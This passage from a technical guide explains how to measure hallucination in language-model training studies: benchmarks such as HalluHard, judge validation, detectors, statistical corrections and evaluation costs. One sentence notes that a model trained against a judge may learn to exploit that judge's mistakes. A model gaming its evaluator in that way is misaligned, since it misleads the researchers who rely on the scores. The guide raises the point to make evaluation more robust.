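Abstaining can raise precision in the same way. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies, and its precision averages 90% on 50 famous people and 40% on 50 obscure ones, or 65% overall. If it learns to decline the obscure half, its average precision on the rest is 90%, although it has gained no knowledge. Declining may well be the right behaviour, but readers can tell that it raised the score only if the study reports how many questions the model declined.

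Along with factual precision, a study should report the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims, the length of the responses and the number of abstentions. The prompted control for long answers is the starting checkpoint, instructed to give a shorter answer containing only facts it is sure of.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the model answers, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

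Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI research tools for lawyers, and 50 are modelled on California bar exams. The research questions draw on papers published up to 2023, so the models probably saw those papers in training. Half of the papers have more than 1,000 citations, and half have between 5 and 30. The medical questions come from published guidelines, including those of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England.

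For these three fields, the judge first checks that the source cited for each claim exists and that the citation details are correct, then checks whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation passes the first check, but the claim fails the second because the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

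Coding answers rarely cite sources, and a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same answer, so the judge reads the whole response. It looks for nonexistent packages, faulty installation commands, and calls to nonexistent functions or options. A response with even one such error counts as a hallucination. The coding rate is therefore a share of responses, while the other rates are shares of claims. The overall figure averages the two kinds.

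To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation-based fields and sampled five claims from each response, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. They used all 200 coding questions. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
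|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped most on research and medical questions, but with search Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases. All the models in the study date from August to December 2025. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* still gives rates of about 30% for the strongest configurations, although the paper's figure for GPT-5.2 with search is 38.2%.

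These rates, including the 60% for Opus 4.5, are much higher than the share of false statements would be. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to the wrong source, gets the source's year wrong, or adds a detail that the source lacks. A model without search can follow the instruction only by citing papers from memory, which is hard to do precisely.

On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad citation from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, correctly cited sources often failed to support the claim. Nearly every claim with a bad citation also failed the second check, which tests for that support, so the remaining failures give an estimate of how often a correctly cited source did not support its claim. With search, that share fell from about three quarters to a quarter for Opus 4.5, but only from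 about two thirds to a half for GPT-5.2.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the models retrieve. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of which exist mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. If this is right, part of GPT-5.2's failure comes from its tools rather than from how it handles text it has read.

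The same study compared levels of reasoning effort, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest setting, though it did not fall steadily in between. Its sampled claims cited 920 different sources at the highest setting and 647 with no reasoning, so the lower rate didn't come from saying less. More effort made almost no difference to Opus 4.5's rate. A comparison of training methods should hold reasoning effort constant, because otherwise researchers may attribute the effect of longer reasoning to the training.

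### Errors carried between turns

In the three citation-based fields, hallucination rates tended to rise from the first turn to the third. The model's input for each answer includes its earlier mistakes, and Fan and colleagues argue that later answers build on them. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, while DeepSeek-Reasoner repeated 16 of 433. In coding, the rates fell, probably because conversations that began with a request to build something narrowed to fixing one function.

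Repeated references show that some errors carry over, but not that these errors cause the whole rise. The follow-up questions may have been harder; the opposite trend in coding suggests that the task matters. A more direct test would be to correct the model's first answer, keep the follow-up question the same, and check whether the second answer improves.

This design also complicates comparisons between models. Because the second model writes its follow-ups in response to the conversation, a starting checkpoint and its trained version get different questions from the second turn onward. If the trained model gives vaguer answers, it may get easier follow-ups. A group can avoid this by writing the follow-ups in advance and giving both models the same ones, though the conversation will be less natural. Either way, the group should report the first turn separately. A mistake that appears in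 all three turns may count three times, which also affects how many conversations the group needs to run.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

HalluHard's rates don't show whether models invent things readily or whether obscure material is just hard to describe correctly. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions. For art and research, they used the same question templates for real but little-known works and for works they had made up. For example, they asked for the dimensions of a real painting shown by a small gallery, and who represented a painting that doesn't exist. Models hallucinated less often on the invented works than on the obscure ones, and abstained more often.

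The proposed explanation is that an invented title does not appear in the training data, whereas an obscure real one appears just enough for the model to attempt an answer. *HalluHard* calls this a "dangerous middle zone", in which the model treats a question as answerable and fills in the missing details with likely ones. If so, tests built from invented names, such as the shuffled species names in *HalluLens*, will underestimate how often a model makes things up about real but little-known subjects. A group that trains a model to abstain should test it on both kinds of name, since the model might learn to recognize invented names without abstaining any more often on obscure real ones.

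HalluHard may be too hard for the models such a group can train. GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, had a hallucination rate of 96.9% on research questions, and the much larger open models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 were above 90%. Rates this high leave almost no room to show that training has made a model worse, as with short questions that are too hard. A group could more easily reuse the method, keeping the two checks and the sampling of five claims per response, but asking about better-known papers.

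One reason Fan and colleagues give for the sampling is that it keeps models comparable when some write fewer, less informative claims. Sampling does stop a long response from outweighing a short one, but it doesn't account for coverage, because a model that makes five safe claims and a model that makes 30 ambitious ones each contribute five claims to the sample. The total number of claims still has to appear beside the rate.

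### When the verdict is wrong

Some verdicts are wrong because the claim is ambiguous. A citation that gives only an author and a year may fit several papers, and the two human annotators in the HalluHard study sometimes disagreed about whether a plausible match was good enough. They also disagreed about paraphrase, with one wanting the claim's own terms to appear in the source and the other accepting a source that clearly expressed the same idea. The automatic judge was similarly inconsistent. It rejected a citation to pages 637–644 because the article runs to page 645, yet in a trademark case it accepted a general rule about puns that the court had never stated. Clear written rules for these borderline cases reduce such mistakes. The next section covers how often judges make them and how to measure this.

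Other verdicts are wrong because a search failed. In one legal example, the automated judge found the court's opinion online but couldn't confirm its volume and page number in the published law reports, so it marked the citation as wrong. A human checker found that the citation was correct. These errors are most common for obscure subjects. Models also hallucinate most about those subjects, so the errors exaggerate a real difference between obscure and famous subjects.

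Missing evidence can also lower a model's measured hallucination rate. Under the instructions for HalluHard's legal judge, a claim is not a hallucination if the page is blocked or fails to load, but it is one if the search finds no matching record. Two unverified citations can therefore receive opposite verdicts for technical reasons. Testers can show this effect by recording each claim as supported, contradicted or no evidence found, and by reporting the rate with and without the last group.

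Web pages may also disappear, move behind a paywall or be corrected, and a search engine may rank its results differently from one month to the next. If a group checks its starting checkpoint in March and its trained model in June, some of the difference in their scores may come from changes in the web. It is safer to generate all the responses first, check them together in random order, and save every page that the judge used. Another group can then repeat the judging after the originals change, although it can't repeat the search.

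### Answers that must stay within a document

Many requests include the document the answer should be based on, such as a contract to summarize or a report to answer questions about. Tests that use such requests measure intrinsic hallucination and also count additions that the document doesn't support. They don't need web search, so they avoid most of the problems with missing and changing pages.

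Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from that document. Three judge models from different companies first reject any response that doesn't properly address the request. They then decide whether the document supports everything in each remaining response, and the final score averages their verdicts. The first stage prevents a model from scoring well by writing one safe sentence. F1 at K addresses the same problem by counting claims.

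Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs a leaderboard based on summaries. Each model summarizes the same set of documents, and a classifier called HHEM compares every summary with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM finds inconsistent with the source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that the leaderboard has run since 2023 and that models still often add unsupported information or contradict a relevant document they were given. Vectara later replaced the original documents and updated its method because so many models had similar scores at the top, so rates from the old and new versions are not comparable.

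Measuring the share of summaries that contain an unsupported claim favours models that write short summaries. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with five claims has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a summary with 20 claims has about an 18% chance. A model that writes the longer summaries would therefore score more than three times worse, even though its error rate per claim is the same. A group that uses this kind of test should compare the lengths of the summaries before and after training, or measure the share of claims that are unsupported instead.

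A low rate on either test is weak evidence of what a model can recall from memory. A model with the encyclopedia entry in its prompt can copy the date of Elsa Tornvall's catalogue even if her name never appeared in its training data. Fan and colleagues argue that results on such tests depend heavily on whether a model can follow the instruction to use only the document. A group that claims to reduce both kinds of hallucination therefore has to test the model with and without the documents and report the two results separately.

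## Choosing and validating the judge

Hallucination rates are calculated from a judge's verdicts, some of which are wrong. A judge that makes the same mistakes about every model will usually still rank the models correctly, but training a model can change the mistakes the judge makes about it. For example, if a model learns to write short, plain sentences, the judge may wrongly flag fewer of its claims, which lowers its measured hallucination rate even if it states just as many falsehoods. A group therefore needs to know how often its judge errs in each arm of the comparison (each training method or untrained control).

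| Judge | What it needs | What it costs | Where it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Written rules and the evidence | About ten hours for ten long responses | Borderline wording |
| Large model with evidence | A reference answer, a document or web search | One or more calls per claim, plus any search fees | Claims that the evidence does not cover |
| Large model without evidence | Only the question and the answer | One call per answer | Falsehoods that it has learned too |
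| Small trained verifier | The evidence and one consumer GPU | Minutes for 1,000 short answers | One false detail in a long text |
| Signals from the tested model | Repeated answers, token probabilities or internal activations | Seconds to minutes per 100 answers | Errors that the model repeats consistently |

### People, large models and small verifiers

Researchers test the other judges by comparing their labels with people's, but people are too slow to check everything. A small group can have people label a sample but needs a program to label the rest.

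Most of the tests in the last two sections use a large model as the judge and give it evidence. Without evidence, the judge has to rely on its own memory. Language models learn from much the same web text, so the judge may well share the tested model's popular misconceptions and accept them. It is also likely to know least about obscure subjects, where models hallucinate most.

A small verifier is a model trained only to decide whether a given text supports a given statement. It can't look for the evidence itself. According to *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, a web overview of research, the 770-million-parameter verifier MiniCheck (2024) matched GPT-4 at fact-checking for 1/400 of the cost. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest standard today.

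HHEM, the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard, is also small enough for almost any laboratory to run. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) report in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* that it takes up 439 megabytes and handles 2,000 tokens in about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. In their test on 1,000 short answers, it finished in ten minutes. KnowHalu, a method that uses a large language model in several stages, needed eight hours to gather evidence and three more to judge it. HHEM caught 67% of the hallucinations and accepted 87% of the correct answers, making it about as accurate as KnowHalu.

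HHEM caught only 32% of the hallucinations in summaries. Zhang and colleagues explain that it gives the whole summary one score, so a single false sentence among many true ones hardly lowers it. Both results come from HaluEval, where a language model wrote most of the hallucinations on request. Hallucinations that a model produces without being asked to may be easier or harder to catch.

Cheung (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, found a similar weakness in two small general-purpose models not specially trained as verifiers. He gave them passages from a retailer's staff handbook, split each answer into sentences, and recorded each model's probability of replying "yes" when asked whether a sentence was correct. The models easily separated correct answers from wholly wrong ones, but had more trouble with answers that gave the right opening hours and the wrong days.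 The test had only about 100 sets of questions, and Cheung chose the cutoffs that gave the best scores on them, so the method would probably do worse on other data. Both studies suggest giving a small verifier one claim at a time, as the claim-by-claim procedure already does.

### Signals from the model itself

Another group of methods, called hallucination detectors, looks for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer. Most of them need no evidence. Semantic entropy, one of the best known, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

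Suppose a tester asks when Elsa Tornvall, the invented botanist of the last section, published her first catalogue of mosses. The encyclopedia gives 1905.

1. Sample several answers. The tester asks the question five times, with the model set to choose its tokens at random according to their probabilities. It replies "1902", "In 1902", "It came out in 1902", "1905" and "1911".
2. Group the answers by meaning. A small language model checks each pair, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The first three form one group, and the last two form a group each.
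3. Work out the probability of each group. With equal weights, the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Where the tester can see how probable the model found each answer, those probabilities serve as the weights.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups. Here H is 0.95 with natural logarithms. Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five different ones 1.61.

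A high entropy suggests that the model is guessing. But if the model replies "1902" all five times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for five replies of "1905". This measure can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently, whether the model learned it from a mistaken source or from its fine-tuning examples. Semantic entropy also raises false alarms when a question has many right answers, such as a request to name a Swedish botanist.

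SelfCheckGPT uses the same kind of repeated answers to check a longer text. In one version, a small model estimates how strongly each sampled answer contradicts each sentence of the main answer. The program averages these estimates for each sentence and uses the highest average as the score for the whole text. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with models behind an API, but it also misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

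A probe is a small classifier that predicts an answer's label from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce while it writes. Researchers fit the probe to activations from many answers that already have labels. Collecting activations requires access to the model's parameters. A probe could in principle catch a consistent error, but only if something in the activations distinguishes the error from a fact.

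### How well the detectors work

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The table gives the AUROC range across the four models for six of the detectors. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens it generated. The probe is SAPLMA, a simple one. The times are averages over four datasets for a 3-billion-parameter model on a data-centre GPU.

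| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Time per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 62–68% | 51–56% | 11 seconds |
| Model grades its own answer | 68–77% | 59–64% | 174 seconds |
| Perplexity | 67–76% | 54–64% | 5 seconds |
| SelfCheckGPT | 63–74% | 59–70% | 441 seconds |
| Semantic entropy | 59–66% | 52–56% | 444 seconds |
| Probe | 74–81% | 57–67% | 5 seconds |

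The probe did best on questions. The two methods that need five extra answers took about a hundred times as long as perplexity and did no better than it on questions. No detector in the table was reliable on summaries. Some results overstate how well the detectors would do in real use. Li and colleagues fitted the probe on labelled answers from the same datasets they used to test it. They also used the test labels to decide whether a high or a low score should count as a warning, so no detector could score below 50%. GPT-4o-mini supplied all the labels, and nobody checked them by hand.

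Semantic entropy did better in the earlier *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which reports an average AUROC of 76% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 62.5% for the same model in *OpenHalDet*. The earlier study used ten sampled answers instead of five, different question sets and its own implementation, and any of these could explain the gap. A group can't assume that a detector's published score will carry over to its own models and questions.

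Earlier scores for several detectors were also too high because many researchers had labelled answers using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with the reference. Suppose the reference is "1905" and the model replies "She published her first catalogue of alpine mosses in 1905". Only one of the ten words matches, which gives a ROUGE score of 0.18. The usual cutoff is 0.3, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. Long answers are often mislabelled like this, so a detector that reacts to length will seem to detect hallucinations.

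*The Illusion of Progress* compares these labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the answers were right. For Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches, switching from the overlap labels to GPT-4o-mini's lowered the AUROC of perplexity from 85% to 58% and that of semantic entropy from 84% to 73%. Answer length alone worked about as well as some of the elaborate detectors. Three people also labelled 200 answers, a difficult sample chosen to include cases where the two kinds of label conflicted. They agreed with 40% of the hallucination labels from word overlap and 74% of those from GPT-4o-mini.

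Detectors have a further drawback in a study of training because training changes the signals they measure. If fine-tuning makes a model give the same answer every time, its semantic entropy falls whether or not the answer is true. A probe fitted to the starting checkpoint may be less accurate on the trained model's activations. Detectors can still help select answers for people to check, and some training methods use their scores as rewards, but they should not provide the verdicts in the final comparison.

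### How instructions change the verdicts

A large model given a reference answer avoids these problems, but its verdicts depend on how its instructions define hallucination. In the earlier example, a model names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a completion date that the reference lacks. A judge told to check whether the reference supports each claim will flag this answer, but one told to look for false claims should accept it if the date is right.

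Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues tested how much this matters in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026). They put 300 questions to three small models, and a person checked all 900 answers for false statements. Seven language models then judged the same answers under different prompts. One prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer. Another told the judge to flag only contradictions and false details, and to accept correct additions.

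Of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the person had found correct, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 under the first prompt and 40 under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 and 24, so it had mostly treated the first prompt as a question about truth. Choosing a stronger model therefore does not make up for an ambiguous instruction. Valjakka and colleagues also tried longer and shorter versions of each prompt with GPT-5-mini, and found that the results depended on the criterion rather than the amount of detail.

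The smallest judges were still unreliable with the second prompt. Llama-3-8B missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations, although it had passed simple test cases written to check that it could apply the rule. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B did better but agreed with the person much less often than the commercial models did. A free general-purpose model of this size is a risky judge, and testing it on a few easy examples won't reveal the problem.

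Even a good judge with the right prompt can err more often on one model's answers than on another's. Two rates describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real hallucinations that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The counts that Valjakka and colleagues published give these values for GPT-5.4 with the second prompt:

| Answers from | Hallucinated, according to the person | Hallucinated, according to the judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
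|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 47.0% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 37.7% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 58.7% | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The person found a gap of 13 points between Mistral and Gemma, and the judge found a gap of 21. Mistral wrote longer answers, which may be why the judge raised more false alarms about them. Training can change the length of a model's answers, so the judge's false alarm rate can also differ between a starting checkpoint and its trained version.

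The final test also needs a held-out judge, one that played no part in selecting training data or giving rewards. Otherwise the model may have learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the model being tested, because models may be lenient towards answers like their own. The results of Valjakka and colleagues show no clear sign of this. Llama-3-8B missed 63% of its own hallucinations, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. But they did not design the study to test for leniency, and results from such a weak judge are little evidence of how stronger ones behave.

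### Labelling a sample from every arm

To measure the judge's errors, people have to label some of the claims it judged. The group draws a random sample from every arm, including claims that the judge accepted. If people check only the flagged claims, they will find the false alarms but none of the misses.

The labelling should be blind. Someone who isn't labelling puts the claims from all arms into one list in random order and removes the arm names and the judge's verdicts. Two people then label every claim separately. They need the response each claim came from, the evidence the judge saved, and written rules for borderline cases. They also need permission to search further, because otherwise they will repeat the judge's mistakes whenever its search failed. After recording their labels, the two discuss the claims they disagree on or ask a third person to decide.

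Raw agreement between the two people can look better than it is. If each of them flags 20% of the claims at random, they will still agree on 68%, mostly by both accepting a claim. Cohen's kappa allows for this. With observed agreement A and agreement expected by chance C,

kappa = (A − C)/(1 − C).

If the two people agree on 90% of the claims, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Valjakka and colleagues had a second person label 300 of their answers and obtained a kappa of 0.81, and the annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* reached 0.80. Both studies used short answers, and claims from long answers are likely to be harder to label. A low kappa in a trial round of about 50 claims usually means the rules need rewriting before the real labelling begins.

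Human labels also contain errors. Valjakka and colleagues compared every judge with one person's labels and did not resolve the disagreements between their two annotators, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be that person's mistakes. Resolving disagreements reduces this problem but can't remove it, since two people may misread a source in the same way.

For each arm, the group then reports kappa, sensitivity and specificity, with the number of claims behind each. These estimates are rough. If 160 of 200 sampled claims are true and the judge accepts 85% of those 160, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 79% to 91%. The labels might not clearly show a five-point difference in specificity between two arms, which is enough to mislead.

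### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

The judge's observed rate is made up of the real hallucinations that it catches and the correct claims that it flags by mistake. Let π be the true rate. Then

observed = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity).

Solving for π gives

π = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and flags 30% of the starting checkpoint's claims. The actual share of false claims is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.75, or 20%. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, the judge flags 180 of them and 120 of the 800 true ones, which makes 300, or the 30% observed.

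Now suppose that training changes only the model's style. It still makes 200 false claims in 1,000, but its plainer sentences are easier to match with the evidence, so the judge's specificity rises to 0.90. The judge flags the same 180 false claims and only 80 true ones, so the observed rate is 26%. The measured rate has fallen by four points, although the model hallucinates as often as before. Testing 100,000 claims would not remove this drop, because the judge's specificity would still differ between the two arms.

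If the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, they make real differences look smaller. Every difference is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75, so a real fall from 20% to 16% appears as a fall of three points. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are low, the correction can be almost useless. For HHEM on summaries, the figures from Zhang and colleagues give 0.32 + 0.79 − 1, or about 0.12. The correction divides by this number, so a chance change of one point in the observed rate becomes a change of almost nine points in the corrected rate.

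Uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity also makes the corrected rate uncertain. Suppose both are estimated from 200 human-labelled claims, 40 of them false, and the judge has flagged 30% of another 2,000. The standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 13% to 27% around the corrected 20%. The 200 human labels alone would give 14% to 26%. The formula helps explain how a false gain arises, but in this example it estimates the rate less precisely than the human labels alone. It can even give an impossible rate, such as −4% if the judge had flagged only 12% of the claims.

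### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the judge's rate on a large set of items and adjusts it by the average difference between people and judge on a smaller labelled set. Suppose the judge finds hallucinations in 26% of 2,000 items. On another 200 items from the same arm, the judge finds 27% and people find 21%. The judge is six points too high on the labelled items, so the estimate is

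26% + (21% − 27%) = 20%.

The calculation needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but it assumes that the 200 items are a random sample from the same arm and that the human labels are right. If the annotators skip claims that take too long to check, the adjustment will reflect the judge's errors only on claims that are easy to check.

The width of the interval depends mostly on how often people and judge disagree on individual items. A difference of 12 items in 200 (54 flagged by the judge against 42 by people) could arise in several ways. Suppose the judge raised 18 false alarms and missed six hallucinations. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the judge's rate on the 2,000 items plus that of the average difference on the 200:

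0.26 × 0.74/2,000 + (24/200 − 0.06²)/200 = 0.00010 + 0.00058 = 0.00068.

The square root is 0.026, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that on either side of the estimate, from about 15% to 25%. The labelled items contribute most of the variance, so running the judge on 20,000 items instead of 2,000 would hardly narrow the interval.

The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of 21%, plus or minus 5.6 points. Adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts reduces the margin to 5.1 points, about as much as 45 more human labels would. A better judge, with 12 false alarms and no missed hallucinations, would reduce the margin to 3.8 points. A worse one, with 30 false alarms and 18 missed hallucinations, would increase it to 7 points, and the group would do better to use the human labels alone.

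A refinement avoids that outcome by giving the judge a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimate = people's rate on the labelled items + w · (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled items).

A weight of 1 gives the estimate above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human labels, and the group can calculate it from the labelled items. In the example with 18 false alarms and six misses, it is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 20.4% with a margin of 4.3 points. With this weight, the judge adds as much precision as nearly 150 extra human labels would. That would save roughly 12 hours of labelling in each arm at the pace of the two students in the HalluHard study, about 12 claims an hour.

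Each arm still needs its own labelled sample, because reusing the starting checkpoint's adjustment would bring back the false four-point gain. If both arms have a margin of error of 4.3 points, the difference between them has a margin of about six, so a real four-point improvement would be hard to tell from chance even after people had labelled 400 items.

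## Where the compute and money go

Checking answers claim by claim costs computing time and API fees as well as people's time. Each response takes computation to write, split into claims and judge, and a comparison of training methods can involve thousands of responses. The total is roughly

cost = arms × seeds × checkpoints × prompts × samples × [generation + claim extraction + claims × (retrieval + judgment)] + human labels.

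A seed is the random starting value of a training run, and repeating a run with new seeds shows how much its results vary by chance. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. "Samples" is the number of responses the model writes to each prompt, and "claims" is the average number of claims in a response. Generation and extraction are costs per response, while retrieval and judgment are costs per claim.

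Suppose a group trains six arms with three seeds each and tests the final checkpoint of every run on 500 prompts. With one response per prompt, that makes 6 × 3 × 500 = 9,000 responses. At 20 claims per response, the judge has to check 180,000 claims. Testing ten checkpoints of each run, to see how hallucination changes during training, raises the totals to 90,000 responses and 1.8 million claims.

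Doubling any of the first five factors doubles everything inside the brackets. Doubling the number of claims doubles only retrieval and judgment, but these make up nearly all the cost in the examples below. Untrained controls add little because they have no training seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Testing the starting checkpoint with both an ordinary prompt and one that invites abstention adds 1,000 responses, or 20,000 claims.

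### What a commercial judge costs

The price depends on how much text the judge reads and writes. The estimates below assume that:

- each response is about 400 tokens long;
- one call extracts all the claims in a response, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 500;
- one web search finds the evidence for each claim;
- one call judges each claim, reading 2,500 tokens (2,000 of evidence, the rest instructions and the claim) and writing 100.

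For one checkpoint per run, this comes to 459 million tokens read and 22.5 million written. The table uses the standard rates for four OpenAI models from *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*. Adi (2026) checked these rates on 8 September 2026. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is promotional. OpenAI listed a web search fee of $10 per 1,000 calls in August 2026, and Anthropic lists the same fee.

| | Price per million tokens, read / written | One checkpoint per run | Ten checkpoints per run |
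|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $119 | $1,188 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $1,188 | $11,880 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2,286 | $22,860 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $5,715 | $57,150 |
| Web search, in addition | $10 per 1,000 searches | $1,800 | $18,000 |

As a judge, Astra costs 48 times as much as Luna for the same work. The group can use its human-labelled sample to check whether Astra is sufficiently more accurate to justify the price. If Luna is the judge, the searches would cost 15 times as much as the model. Cheaper search is available. For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues paid $0.11 to search for about 120 claims, and at that rate 180,000 claims would cost about $165. Searching a saved copy of Wikipedia would cost almost nothing, but it covers fewer subjects.

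Judging is rarely urgent, so it can run as batch jobs, which don't need an immediate reply. CostBench, a website that tracks prices, lists a 50% discount on the GPT-5.6 models for batch jobs. That would reduce the Terra bill from $1,188 to $594.

Caching saves money when several claims share the same evidence. Suppose Terra, acting as the judge, checks 20 claims against one document of 10,000 tokens. If it rereads the document for each claim, the document alone costs $0.40. If the provider caches the document after the first call and charges a tenth of the usual rate for it on later calls, the total falls to about $0.06. Anthropic lets users combine its caching and batch discounts.

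### What an open judge and human labels cost

A group can instead run an openly available judge on rented GPUs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an account of evaluation costs from the research group EvalEval, prices an H100, a data-centre GPU, at $2.50 an hour. The judging speed depends on the model, the length of the evidence and the software. At one claim per second, 180,000 claims take 50 hours and cost $125. Judging ten checkpoints per run takes 500 hours and costs $1,250. At four claims per second, these costs fall to about $31 and $313.

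These speeds are assumptions, so a group should time its own judge on 1,000 claims before setting a budget. Extraction would add a few hours. At one claim per second, the open judge costs about as much as Luna, so renting GPUs may not save money. A group that owns its GPU pays no rent, but it can't train on that GPU while the judge is running.

Generating the responses takes little compute by comparison. The 9,000 responses contain 3.6 million tokens. A small model running at 1,000 tokens per second would generate them in an hour, plus the time to load 18 trained models.

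Human labels can cost more than any of this. Labelling 200 claims from each of the six trained arms and the starting checkpoint makes 1,400 claims. One person would need about 117 hours at the HalluHard students' pace of about 12 claims an hour. Having two people label every claim would take about 233 hours, or about $4,700 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The students also extracted the claims by hand, so checking alone may go faster. The cost grows with the number of arms, but not with the number of checkpoints if the group labels claims only from the final ones.

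### What raises the bill

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict writes more tokens, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. If Terra wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each claim, the study would cost an extra $2,160, almost tripling the model charges. If the tested models needed 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each response, generation would take 13.5 hours instead of one.

Longer evidence has a similar effect. OpenAI charges for the text its search tool returns as well as for the search, and for two of its older small models it bills a fixed 8,000 tokens per search. Giving Terra 8,000 tokens of evidence per claim instead of 2,000 would also add $2,160. Some checkers search repeatedly. Five searches per claim, as in SAFE, would raise search fees from $1,800 to $9,000.

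Sampling several responses to each prompt multiplies almost all of the work. Five responses per prompt would give 45,000 responses and 900,000 claims. Running the judge five times on each claim is cheaper, because the program can reuse the response, the extracted claims and the evidence.

Three-turn conversations triple the number of responses and claims, and the model must also process the earlier turns before each new answer. With 100-token questions and 400-token answers, it processes 100 tokens before its first answer, 600 before its second and 1,100 before its third. If another model writes the follow-up questions, those calls cost extra.

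An automatic check is cheap for one response but expensive across a study. With Terra and one search per claim, checking a response costs about 33 cents: 13 for the model and 20 for the searches. A person checking 12 claims an hour would need an hour and 40 minutes. But 9,000 automatic checks cost $2,988, and evaluating ten checkpoints per run raises that to $29,880. If the group then finds a mistake in the judge's instructions, it has to pay for all the judgments again, though not for the searches if it saved the evidence.

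Checking time also grows with the number of responses. VeriScore takes 100 seconds per response, so checking 9,000 responses one after another would take 250 hours, and checking 90,000 would take more than three months. Running many checks at once would take less time but cost the same.

The number of checkpoints is often the easiest factor to cut. Short questions with known answers need no claim extraction or search. If Terra reads 300 tokens and writes ten to grade each answer, grading 9,000 answers costs about $6.50, or $65 for ten checkpoints per run. A group can track training with short questions and save claim-by-claim checking for the final checkpoints. Hugging Face describes a similar approach, Flash-HELM, which runs cheap tests on every model and spends more only on the best ones. But short questions may miss changes in long answers, so the group still needs to check long answers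 from every arm. Using fewer prompts or claims also saves money but makes the results less certain.

### What other evaluations have cost

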